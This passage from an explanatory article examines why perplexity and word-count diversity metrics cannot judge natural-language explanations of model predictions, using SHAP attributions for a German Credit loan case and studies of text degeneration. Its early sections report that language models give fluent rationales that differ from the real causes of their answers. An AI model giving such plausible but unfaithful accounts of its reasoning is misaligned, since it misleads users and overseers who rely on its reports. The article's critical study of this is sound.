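# Why perplexity and word-count statistics cannot judge natural-language explanations of machine-learning predictions

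## Explanations of predictions and what it means to judge them

A natural-language explanation is a written account of why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. The model may be a credit-scoring system that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, or a language model that answers questions about a passage of text. The prediction comes from a computation that nobody can follow by hand, and the explanation describes it in readable prose. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) classes such explanations as "local", meaning that each concerns one decision rather than the model's general workings. The wider field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

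Developers of systems that write explanations need to check whether the explanations are good. A common and inexpensive way is to calculate a surface statistic, a score that depends only on the words of the explanation and not on the input, the model or the prediction. Perplexity, for example, measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and other statistics measure how often a text repeats words. People mean several different things by a good explanation, and what these scores can show depends on which meaning is used.

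### Two kinds of explanation

Some explanations start as a feature attribution, a list that gives each input feature a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. A second program turns the list into sentences by filling in a template or prompting a language model. In others, a language model answers a question and gives its own reasons in free text, either after the answer or before it (chain-of-thought reasoning). Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two kinds on reading-comprehension questions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. One of their attribution templates begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and then quotes the highest-scoring passages. For the free-text reasons, they asked the model that had answered the question to justify its answer from the passage.

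A reader can check a sentence written from an attribution against the attribution list, but free-text reasons have no such list. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the answer. Language models also write reasons for answers they did not choose. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, gave models a question and its answer and asked for an explanation. In one example, ChatGPT said that a question about ten apples on a tree, three of which fall off, was a math problem because "it involves counting and determining the new quantity of apples". The reason is sensible, but it cannot describe how ChatGPT reached the answer, because the answer was already in the prompt. *LLMs Should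 Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) considers cases where the stated reasons for an answer differ from its causes, and concludes that a coherent rationale earns a model credit only for generating rationales.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is the most relevant attribution method here. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction when nothing is known about the case, then adds the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The size of the move usually depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

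SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a lecture course at the University of Munich, has a small worked case. A random forest, which is a model that combines many decision trees, predicts bike rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. Its average prediction is 4,515, and for one observation it predicts 2,573. Three features have six possible orders:

- In two of them humidity comes first, and it raises the expected prediction from 4,515 to 4,635, a change of +120.
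- In one it comes after temperature alone, with a change of −27.
- In one it comes after wind speed alone, with a change of +91.
- In two it comes last, with a change of −50.

Humidity's SHAP value is 34, the average over the six orders. The same calculation gives −1,654 for temperature and −323 for wind speed.

These values have an additive property. The base value plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction:

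prediction = base value + SHAP value of feature 1 + … + SHAP value of feature M

In the bike case, 4,515 + 34 − 1,654 − 323 = 2,572, which matches the prediction apart from rounding. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive method has this property while also assigning zero to missing features and never lowering a feature's value when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

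The proof leaves some choices open. Calculating an expected prediction with some features "unknown" requires deciding how to fill them in. They can be drawn from background data regardless of the known features, or conditionally on them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these two options agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are. They also warn against treating attributions as causal effects. A temperature value of −1,654 does not mean that better weather would have brought 1,654 more rentals. A writer who uses "because" to describe an attribution may therefore claim more than it supports.

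### One loan decision in numbers and in words

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give an example simple enough to check by hand. They trained a random forest on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan records and calculated SHAP values for individual applicants. The model predicted that one of these applicants was a good credit risk.

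| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 | towards bad risk |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 | towards good risk |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 | towards good risk |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 | towards good risk |
| Sex | female | −0.03 | towards good risk |

The last column needs some care. A SHAP value is positive or negative relative to whatever number the model puts out, and here, in the reading that Cedro and Martens adopt for their narrative, a larger number means a worse risk. The most important feature in the list therefore counted against the outcome that the model predicted. The four negative values add up to −0.22 and outweigh the +0.13. (The caption in the paper describes the case as a high credit risk, but the explanations under it, like the arithmetic, point to a good one.)

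Cedro and Martens put these numbers into words in two ways. Their "description" is a list in sentence form. It gives the prediction, then "The most important feature is Credit amount (3,632 EUR)", followed by the SHAP value, then "The second most important feature is Age (22)", and so on down to the fifth. Their "narrative" connects the same facts. The credit amount "on its own pushes the decision toward bad credit risk", the applicant's age "acts as the strongest counterweight", and the remaining features add enough to the favourable side to outweigh the credit amount.

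The narrative is easier to follow and, unlike the description, states whether each number means a higher or lower risk. Without that information, a reader who sees "Good Credit Risk" and then "+0.13" will probably conclude that the large loan helped. Language models appear to have made the same kind of mistake. Cedro and Martens ran several existing explanation methods on the same applicant (with the loan's duration, also at −0.03, replacing its purpose), and the resulting texts give conflicting accounts of how the applicant's age of 22 affected the prediction. In one it "contributed to a higher risk classification", and in another it "slightly reduced the risk". Both statements are grammatical and confident, but only the second is right under the paper's own reading.

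### Five things a score might measure

A score for explanations might be meant to measure fluency, plausibility, faithfulness, support for the predicted label, or usefulness to a reader. Researchers do not always use these words in the same way, but an explanation can have one of these properties without another.

Fluency is how smoothly a text reads as ordinary prose. An explanation can be fluent without being relevant to the answer it accompanies. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired answers about one image with explanations written for another. Four people rated a sample of their texts from 1 to 5. The mismatched explanations averaged 4.08 for readability but 1.88 for whether they read as reasoning for the answer. The sample held only about a dozen texts of each type, though the gap is wide.

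Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it independently of whether the explanation is correct. Plausibility also depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a layperson may accept technical medical language in which a doctor would notice a flaw. For the loan applicant, XAIstories, a method that prompts a language model to tell the story of a prediction, produced the remark that the above-average credit amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability". Many readers would find this reasonable, but the credit amount counted against the applicant, so the remark is plausible but unfaithful. The prompt makes such remarks likely because it instructs the model to suggest why each feature mattered and to use outside knowledge.

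Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the model's prediction. The list-like description of the loan decision copies every SHAP value exactly, but an applicant who reads it still cannot tell whether asking for 3,632 euros helped or hurt. It is faithful to the attribution without being of much use. The attribution itself may not be faithful to the model, so prose written from SHAP values can go wrong at two points. The narrative has a subtler kind of error. In its second sentence, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, a sequence that comes from the storytelling. SHAP values are averages over all orders of the features, so nothing in them corresponds to a first step.

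An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If a model rejects a reliable borrower for a foolish reason, a faithful explanation reports that reason. Faithful explanations are valuable largely because they expose such flaws. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

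Support for the predicted label is the degree to which the stated reasons, if true, favour the model's output. A text that credited the applicant with a long record of repaid loans would strongly support "good risk", but it would be unfaithful because no such record is among the features that moved the prediction. A text can also fail to support the predicted label. The model predicted that this applicant was a good risk, but one of the texts that Cedro and Martens generated ends with the credit amount "tipping the prediction toward a higher risk classification", so a reader with only that text would guess the wrong decision.

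Cai and colleagues measured support with an entailment model, a language model trained to estimate whether one statement follows from another. The model assigned ordinary justifications an average probability of 0.695 of supporting their answer. It assigned 0.002 to a placebo explanation, which reads like an explanation but contains no information about the case at hand. Such a measure requires the answer as well as the explanation, so it uses more than the explanation's words, but it does not require knowing whether the answer is true. Many of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and their explanations could still support them. An explanation may also score well by repeating the answer without giving a reason, a problem researchers call label leakage.

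Usefulness depends on what the reader wants to do. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a shopper who searches for a bicycle and is recommended a helmet. A shopper in a hurry needs only to hear that helmets make cycling safer, while a careful shopper may want to know what the law requires. Other readers want to predict what the model will output, and simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can do this. Hong and Roth found that stiffly worded explanations could still help with this. Their sentence template, which does little more than quote the influential passages, raised the accuracy of predictions about one model's answers by 16.9 percentage points, whereas a more fluent rewriting of attribution evidence raised it by 1.7. The predictor was another language model, so the result does not show that people would benefit in the same way.

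The five properties are not wholly independent. A garbled text will convince few people, and Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, however clear its advice. They add that a faithful explanation may be too technical to act on. A high score for one property is therefore weak evidence for the others at best, and experiments are needed to establish how weak.

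### Why researchers use surface statistics

The case for surface statistics is mainly practical. Cedro and Martens ran seven explanation methods on 30 instances from each of six datasets, which produced 1,260 texts. A computer can score all of them quickly. Having three people read each one would take 3,780 readings, and changing a single prompt would mean repeating some of them. Cedro and Martens describe user studies as costly and hard to reproduce across datasets and tasks. Anyone can reproduce a word count exactly by using the same text and the same rules for splitting it into words. Reproducing a perplexity score also requires the same scoring model.

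A second reason is the lack of a reference text to compare with. Reference-based metrics, such as the BLEU score from machine translation, measure how closely a text resembles one that a human wrote. No such text exists for the loan applicant, and it is not obvious who could write one, since the explanation should describe the model's reasons, not a loan officer's. Even where people have written explanations, they often explain the same decision differently. Statistics that need no reference, such as perplexity and word counts, avoid this problem.

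Because of these advantages, recent work on explanations still reports surface statistics, though for different purposes. Cai and colleagues report perplexity and distinct-n, a measure of how varied the word sequences are, as a control to check whether their explanations affected judges through text quality or through content. Zhu and colleagues describe vocabulary with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and report separate scores for how convincing and how acceptable the explanations are. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) uses language models to explain logical rules extracted from large databases of facts. It reports perplexity because some of the experiments lacked reference texts, and describes it as a measure of fluency and coherence that does not indicate whether an explanation is correct. To assess correctness, three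 trained annotators compared each explanation with its rule.

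## Perplexity as a measure of explanation quality

To calculate a text's perplexity, a language model reads it from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The calculation uses the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

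Suppose an explanation has four tokens, "Age lowered the risk", and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/256. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability, which here equals the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

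The perplexity formula uses only the text, so a claim and its reverse can have the same score. If "raised" also has a probability of 1/4 in this position, and the later words keep their probabilities, "Age raised the risk" has a perplexity of 4 too.

Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, scored the same short statements with two models. For statements from GPT-4o's explanations, the average perplexity over four runs was between 95 and 103 with Llama-3-8B and between 71 and 77 with Mistral-7B. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) found that larger models tend to give lower values, and treats scores from different models as comparable only to a degree, even when the models share training data and vocabulary. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation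 and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that when a model scores both its own writing and human writing, the human writing generally has a higher perplexity. A perplexity of 15 can therefore be judged only by comparison with another text scored by the same model.

### From predictable text to good text

Researchers who treat low perplexity as a sign of quality assume that probable text is fluent and that fluent text is good. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives the reasoning: if a model has learned from human writing, more probable text should be more human-like, and people should rate it more highly. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) follows the usual practice of scoring generated text by perplexity. It scores abstracts with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and attributes the "highest fluency" to the system with the lowest perplexity.

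Fluency is already a doubtful sign of a good explanation, because a fluent text can misreport the model's reasons. It is easier to test whether probable text is fluent, since this requires only a scoring model and some text of known quality.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They used the large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of good and featured Wikipedia articles. They assumed that all the passages were of high quality, so a sound measure should have given them similar scores, and worse scores after the researchers damaged the text.

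The scores varied with passage length. Passages shorter than 25 tokens had widely varying perplexities, mostly between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages had lower perplexities, which became fairly stable above 100 tokens. One of the paper's examples helps explain why longer passages score lower. The sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has a perplexity of 187.9 by itself, and the sentence before it, also about Nero, has 77.3. Together they have a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either. Averaging would give about 107, so most of the further drop to 60.6 presumably comes from context, because the first sentence about Nero makes the second easier to predict.

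A single rare word also raises the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. In the four-token example, replacing "lowered" with a word of probability 1/1,024 would raise the perplexity from 4 to 16. In a 40-token text, the same substitution would raise it by about 15%. A one-sentence explanation is therefore at a disadvantage against a five-sentence one, regardless of their content.

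Damaging the text often improved its perplexity score. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. A single repetition lowered it to 36, and perplexity rose in only 2.4% of the passages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop comes from the added length.

The means need some caution because a few passages had extremely high perplexity (the standard deviation of the original scores was 3,546). Repeating just the final token once lowered the mean from 412 to 235, which the paper counts as a reduction, but it raised the perplexity of 70% of the passages. For longer repetitions, the mean and the individual passages agree, so the conclusion is much safer.

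Punctuation also affected perplexity. On a differently filtered sample with a mean perplexity of 169, removing only the last punctuation mark raised the mean to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. These means have the same problem with extreme values, and the change was largest in short passages. Still, a missing full stop hardly affects a reader, and a developer comparing two explanation systems could mistake a difference in punctuation for a difference in quality.

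Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a current scoring model. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating long texts, still scores its output with GPT-2 large and warns that a lower perplexity may come from heavy repetition. *Look It Up* (2026), on hiding identifying marks in generated text, uses the much newer Gemma 4 31B. It cites the criticism by Wang and colleagues and reports perplexity "only because it is customary". It does not test repetition or punctuation, so its results cannot show whether a newer scorer has the same weaknesses.

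### Scoring the loan explanations

Cedro and Martens scored their two accounts of the loan applicant's decision with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The list-like description had a perplexity of 4.65, and the narrative had 15.10. A developer who followed the rule that lower perplexity is better would choose the list.

Cedro and Martens also calculated each text's perplexity up to the end of each sentence, which shows where the difference arises.

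| Sentences included | Description | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491.33 | 117.86 |
| 2 | 65.44 | 30.26 |
| 3 | 17.75 | 17.79 |
| 4 | 9.27 | 18.46 |
| 5 | 6.27 | 20.97 |
| 6 | 4.65 | 15.10 |

The opening sentences both give the prediction and are almost the same, but the narrative adds "for this applicant", and those three words reduce its perplexity to less than a quarter of the other's. This is another example of the length effect, and after three sentences the two texts have about the same perplexity.

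From there the description's perplexity keeps falling because its sentences share a pattern. After two or three examples, Llama can predict most of the wording. It cannot so easily predict the feature's name, the applicant's value and the SHAP value, which are the only new information in each sentence. The narrative's wording changes from one sentence to the next, and its perplexity rises slightly until a final sentence that repeats the prediction brings it down.

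The description is faithful to the SHAP values, so there is some case for choosing it. But its low perplexity has little to do with its faithfulness. A list with the same wording and all the signs reversed would probably score about as well.

Repeated wording also had lower perplexity across the six datasets that Cedro and Martens used. The two methods that fill in fixed templates always scored lowest. On the German Credit data they scored 4.30 and 4.48, while methods that prompt a language model scored between 8.95 and 13.40. According to the explanation from TalkToModel, the lowest scorer, the model predicted a good credit risk and the credit amount "has a positive influence on the prediction". This wording is as easy to misread as the bare +0.13, and in the same way.

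Texts with no explanatory content also do well on perplexity. Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately empty explanation, with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is", and it had a perplexity of 17.37, close to the narrative's 15.10. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the placebo explanation had the lowest perplexity, at 32.25, while explanations that gave actual reasons for the answer averaged between 45 and 60. Stock phrases about "considering all relevant factors" are easy to predict because they fit almost any case.

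### Why the most probable text is not the best

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explained much of this by studying decoding, the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the continuation with the highest total probability. If probable text were good text, these methods should produce the best writing.

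The researchers used GPT-2 large to continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then calculated the passages' perplexity with the same model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
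| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The two methods that select for high probability produced text with far lower perplexity than human writing, and often got stuck in loops. One continuation is mostly the name of a Mexican university, repeated. The loops form because each repetition makes the next more probable, as Holtzman and colleagues found for the vast majority of phrases they tried. The same effect would explain why perplexity fell sharply when Wang and colleagues repeated the ends of their passages.

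Sampling from all tokens had the opposite problem. It occasionally picked very improbable words and produced nonsense, including an invented animal called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should match the perplexity of human text, and nucleus sampling came close. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious and so do not aim for the most predictable wording.

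Other work supports the view that good text falls in a middle range of perplexity. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared the probability of sentences with human ratings. Ratings generally rose with probability, but the most probable sentences were surprisingly poor, which the paper calls the "likelihood trap". In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), Meister, Wiher and colleagues propose that good text carries about as much information as human language does on average, and their preliminary results with human ratings fit this. Lowering perplexity can therefore improve incoherent text, but it stops helping somewhere near the perplexity of ordinary writing.

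The 2019 results may not fully apply to explanations, because Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended continuation, where almost anything can follow. They note that repetition is less of a problem when the input closely determines the output, as when a program turns data into text. Writing an explanation from SHAP values is a task of this kind, and current language models rarely loop endlessly when doing it. Template explanations, however, repeat themselves by design, so the effect on perplexity remains, though for a different reason.

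Current language models also write more predictably than people. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three of them rewrote personal narratives. The originals had a GPT-2 perplexity of 22.8, and GPT-5.4's versions had 17.7. A system could therefore lower the perplexity of its explanations by having another model rewrite them, without correcting any errors.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) analysed 8,005 conference papers and found that reviewers' ratings increased slightly with perplexity. The correlations were as low as 0.03, too weak to predict the rating of an individual paper, but if lower perplexity meant higher quality, they should have been negative.

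### Matching human perplexity instead

If the lowest perplexity is the wrong target, a developer might look for explanations whose perplexity is close to that of human writing. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, give reasons to distrust this as well. They begin with a change in how researchers use the measure. Perplexity was originally a test of language models: the text is a fixed set of human writing, and the model that predicts it better gets the lower score. When researchers judge generated text, they fix the scoring model and let the text vary. The two uses decompose differently:

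- Testing a model on human text: average surprise = entropy of the human text + divergence of the model from it
- Testing generated text with a fixed scorer: average surprise = entropy of the generated text + divergence of the generator from the scorer

Entropy here measures variety, and dividing average surprise by the length of the text gives the logarithm of perplexity. When the human text is fixed, its entropy is the same for every model, so a lower score can only mean a better model. The entropy of generated text depends on the system that generates it, so a system can lower its score by writing more like the scorer's training text or just by producing less varied text. A system that always outputs the scorer's most probable text gets the best possible score.

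Franca and Tong then built generators that need no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6 under GPT-2 large, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for text from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. The perplexity is low because common words in a regular cycle are predictable, even though they don't form sentences.

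Averaging perplexity over many texts can also mislead. *Open CDLM* (2026) mixed 205 repetitive texts (perplexity 4.14) with 307 texts stitched together at random (22.16). The mixture scored 11.32, about 25% better than the reference, although every text in it was defective. A developer who averages perplexity over hundreds of explanations could likewise get a respectable score from a mix of rigid templates and confused prose. There are also few human-written explanations from which to set a target score.

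### Combining probability with human ratings

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) proposed a way of using probability that does not treat it as a measure of quality. Their method, in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, is called HUSE. It tests whether a classifier can tell a system's sentences from human ones using two numbers for each sentence:

- the log-probability that the system itself gives the sentence, divided by its length
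- the average of 20 people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how typical the sentence is

HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 0 means it can always tell the system's sentences from human ones. The researchers prove that the best possible classifier needs only a sentence's probability under the system and its probability in human writing. The second probability is unknown, so HUSE uses the human ratings instead. In a test on Reddit comments, the ratings correlated strongly with how often a sentence occurred (r = 0.92).

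When Hashimoto and colleagues adjusted a news-headline summarisation system to favour more probable words, a score based on human ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92. This supports the link between probability and quality, at least in single-sentence headlines. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, because the system had lost variety and the classifier could use the probabilities to detect this. The human ratings missed the loss because people who read one sentence at a time cannot notice that a system always writes the same kind of sentence.

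Holtzman and colleagues applied HUSE to their own decoding methods. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, while a setting with a perplexity of only 3.48 scored 0.08.

HUSE would be of limited use for explanations. It evaluates a system from a collection of its sentences, so it cannot be used to assess the explanation that one loan applicant receives. It also needs human-written sentences for comparison and 20 ratings for each sentence, whereas perplexity was attractive because it avoids that human effort. Its raters judge whether a sentence is typical, and a typical sentence may still describe the model incorrectly.

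### Confident wrong predictions

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical criticism of using perplexity to choose between models according to how well they predict known correct answers.

In their main proof, a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a decoder-only Transformer, the standard type of model, meets a mild condition on how it represents positions and can copy some string correctly and confidently however long the string becomes. Then, beyond a certain length, there must be another string that the model copies wrongly while its perplexity stays almost as low as on the first. If the model is completely certain of the original string, its perplexity on the wrongly copied strings approaches 1, the perfect score, as they get longer.

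Changing one digit in a very long input barely alters the output of such a model, so the model still reproduces the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. Perplexity averages that error over all the digits. If a model gives 999 correct digits a probability of almost 1 each and the remaining one a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only about 1.014, even though the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues saw the expected pattern in a small model trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

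Perplexity can also mislead because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and confident errors raise it sharply. A model that chooses between two answers, is right 70% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6 has a perplexity of about 1.88. A model that is right 75% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of about 2.20, so selecting by perplexity would reject the more accurate model. The same conflict appeared in an experiment with a model trained to determine whether a string has an odd number of ones. On strings of familiar length, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (r = −0.94). On much longer strings, the correlation became positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the highest perplexities.

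This result applies to explanations only by analogy, because perplexity averages over tokens in both cases. Someone who scores an explanation has no correct text to compare it with and is not trying to evaluate the scoring model. The loan narrative is more than 100 tokens long. If one wrong word reversed the direction of a feature and was ten times less probable than the right word, the perplexity of a 120-token text would rise by about 2%, from 15.1 to 15.4. Differences in length and wording would hide a change of that size, and the wrong word may not be less probable at all.

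### Scoring one assumption at a time

Perplexity is more likely to be useful when the text is a single claim and the comparison changes little else, which is how Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used it. Explanations written from SHAP values often add background assumptions to make a feature's effect sound reasonable. An explanation of a football prediction might state that a team's many fouls reduced its chances of an award because aggressive play is not appreciated. The SHAP values can confirm the direction of the effect, but not what people appreciate in football.

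The researchers had GPT-4o extract each assumption as a separate sentence, then calculated its perplexity with a smaller model. They checked the claims about the SHAP values by other means. In their example, the perplexity of "Exercise is unhealthy" under Llama-3-8B is almost three times that of "Exercise is healthy". The sentences differ in only one word, so length and style can explain little of the gap. Extracting each assumption also removes surrounding text that might have made it seem reasonable.

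In a first trial, the researchers took 50 extracted assumptions at random, set aside three that were actually statements about the data, and rewrote the other 47 by hand to make them less reasonable. As hoped, perplexity rose for most of them (42), and it fell slightly for the other five. The largest rise came from reversing a claim about absences and attendance, one version of which is almost true by definition. The largest fall came from a claim about how an active social life affects a student's grades, which people could argue either way.

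The method did much worse on explanations that a language model had written from false information. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of importance and the signs in the SHAP tables, then asked four language models to explain the results. The false tables should have led to stranger assumptions and higher perplexities. Instead, average perplexity fell for Llama-3-70B and Mistral Large in all four repetitions, with either of two scoring models. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed.

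The researchers' explanation is that a language model looks for the most plausible account of the table it has been given, rather than simply writing the opposite of a sensible assumption. It sometimes departs from the table in ways that make the account more believable. The hand-altered sentences were implausible because people had made them so. A language model's mistakes are likely to be more persuasive, and those are the mistakes a developer needs to catch.

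Even if the method worked perfectly, it would measure plausibility and could count against faithful explanations. A faithful explanation of the loan decision has to include the fact that the applicant's age of 22 counted in her favour. An added sentence claiming that young people are safer borrowers would probably have a higher perplexity than the more familiar claim that they are riskier. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues recommend examining an assumption more closely when its perplexity is unexpectedly high, but not relying on the score alone, since spelling and uncommon phrasing also affect it.

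## Distinct-n, type-token ratio and other word counts

A text stuck in a loop can get an excellent perplexity score, but word counts detect the loop directly. They compare the number of different words, or of different word sequences, with the total, and they need no language model. Four of them are common:

- **Type-token ratio:** the number of different words (types) divided by the number of all words (tokens, which here means whole words).
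- **Distinct-1:** the same calculation, usually applied to many texts joined together.
- **Distinct-2:** the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the number of all such pairs.
- **Self-BLEU:** the average similarity of the texts in a set. A program scores each text with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, using the other texts as references.

Higher values of the first three mean more variety, while a higher self-BLEU means that the texts are more alike.

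The explanation "Age lowered the risk. Housing lowered the risk." has eight words, five of them different, so its type-token ratio and distinct-1 are both 5/8, or 0.63. It has seven word pairs, counting the one that crosses the full stop. "Lowered the" and "the risk" each occur twice, so five of the pairs are different and distinct-2 is 5/7, or 0.71. Self-BLEU cannot be calculated for this explanation alone because it requires at least two texts.

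Suppose that both features did lower the risk, but a faulty system writes "Age raised the risk" in the first sentence. The text then has six different words and six different word pairs. The type-token ratio rises to 0.75 and distinct-2 to 0.86, because the mistake introduced a new word.

### Dull replies, loops and templates

Distinct-1 and distinct-2 come from research on dialogue systems. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, studied models trained on large collections of conversations to reply to messages. The most probable reply was often "I don't know", whatever the message. On film dialogue, four such stock phrases made up 32% of one model's replies.

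The researchers changed how the system chose a reply, so that a reply which would suit almost any message lost its advantage. They rejected perplexity as a measure because the new method deliberately avoided the most probable text. Instead they counted the different words and word pairs in all the replies together. (They divided both counts by the number of words, whereas later work usually divides pairs by pairs.)

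On Twitter conversations, low diversity was a sign of dull replies, but the most diverse system was not the best. The new method raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270, and human judges preferred its replies to the old ones. Two older systems based on machine translation scored even higher, at 0.351 and 0.358, yet the judges preferred the new method to these by a wider margin. The researchers had asked the judges to favour replies that were specific to the message, a quality the dull replies lacked.

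The counts are good at detecting loops. A phrase of ten different words repeated twelve times has a distinct-1 of 10/120, or 0.08. The counts also detect templates. In Cedro and Martens's benchmark on six datasets, the two template methods had distinct-2 scores between 0.56 and 0.63, while the methods that prompt a language model mostly scored above 0.9. A developer can use these scores to check whether a system's prose is formulaic, although reading two or three explanations would show the same thing.

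### One text or a whole set

"I don't know" has three different words out of three, so it gets a perfect distinct-1 score when scored alone. If a system gives this reply to 1,000 messages, the pooled score is 3/3,000, or 0.001. Li and colleagues designed the formula to detect systems that keep writing the same text, which requires the pooled score. Cedro and Martens used it on individual explanations, where it can show whether an explanation repeats its own words but not whether the system keeps writing the same explanation.

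Zhu and colleagues used self-BLEU to measure how similar the explanations of different answers were. They note that a system that explains every answer with "It is what it is" would have a self-BLEU of 1.0. A high self-BLEU is a useful warning sign because an explanation that fits every answer doesn't help a reader understand a particular one.

A high pooled similarity can also be appropriate. If a credit model relies on the same few features for most applicants, accurate explanations of its decisions should resemble each other, and two applicants with identical data should arguably receive identical explanations. Each applicant reads only one explanation, so they would not notice the repetition. The pooled score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the underlying attributions vary, and that information is not in the text.

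### Longer texts score lower

Every word adds to the total, but only a word that has not occurred before adds to the number of different words. Common words such as "the" and "of" appear early in a text and then recur. The loan narrative from Cedro and Martens shows this effect. The counts below leave out numbers and treat "applicant's" as "applicant".

| Sentences included | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio |
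|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 31 | 26 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 53 | 38 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 69 | 49 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 88 | 63 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 115 | 74 | 0.64 |

A system that stopped after the first sentence would get a perfect score, although that sentence only announces the prediction.

Length probably also explains a difference between the two template methods in the benchmark. On the German Credit data, TalkToModel had a type-token ratio of 0.35 and the other method 0.40. Their wording is almost the same, but in the printed examples the lower-scoring TalkToModel gives more information, covering five features to the other method's four.

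*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found the same problem in pooled sets. It compared 500 news articles with their first three sentences by compression ratio, the original file size divided by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less diversity. The full articles scored 2.62 and the openings 2.37, but both scored 2.27 after the researchers cut the texts to equal lengths. They conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable and that anyone reporting such a score should also report the length.

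### Corrections for length

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by a different number. Suppose someone draws C words at random from a vocabulary of V equally common words. The probability that a particular word never comes up is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. Expectation-adjusted distinct compares the actual number of different words, N, with this expectation:

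expectation-adjusted distinct = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

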